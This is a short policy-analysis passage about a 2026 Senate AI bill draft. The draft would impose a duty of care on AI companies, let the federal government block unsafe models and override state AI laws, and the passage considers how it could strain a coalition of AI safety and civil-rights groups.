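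A later Senate proposal would put more strain on the alliance. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. These measures resemble the two most important protections that SB 53 dropped from SB 1047. The draft would also override state AI laws and, depending on how Congress defined them, could end state protections against algorithmic discrimination. An AI safety organization might reasonably value a national power to stop a dangerous release more than every state AI law combined, but a civil-rights group would have little reason to agree.

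Neither draft is known to have become law by early December 2026. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute signed a letter that spring asking for federal legislation to be "a floor, not a ceiling". If the Senate's version advances, they will have to keep to that position or justify departing from it.
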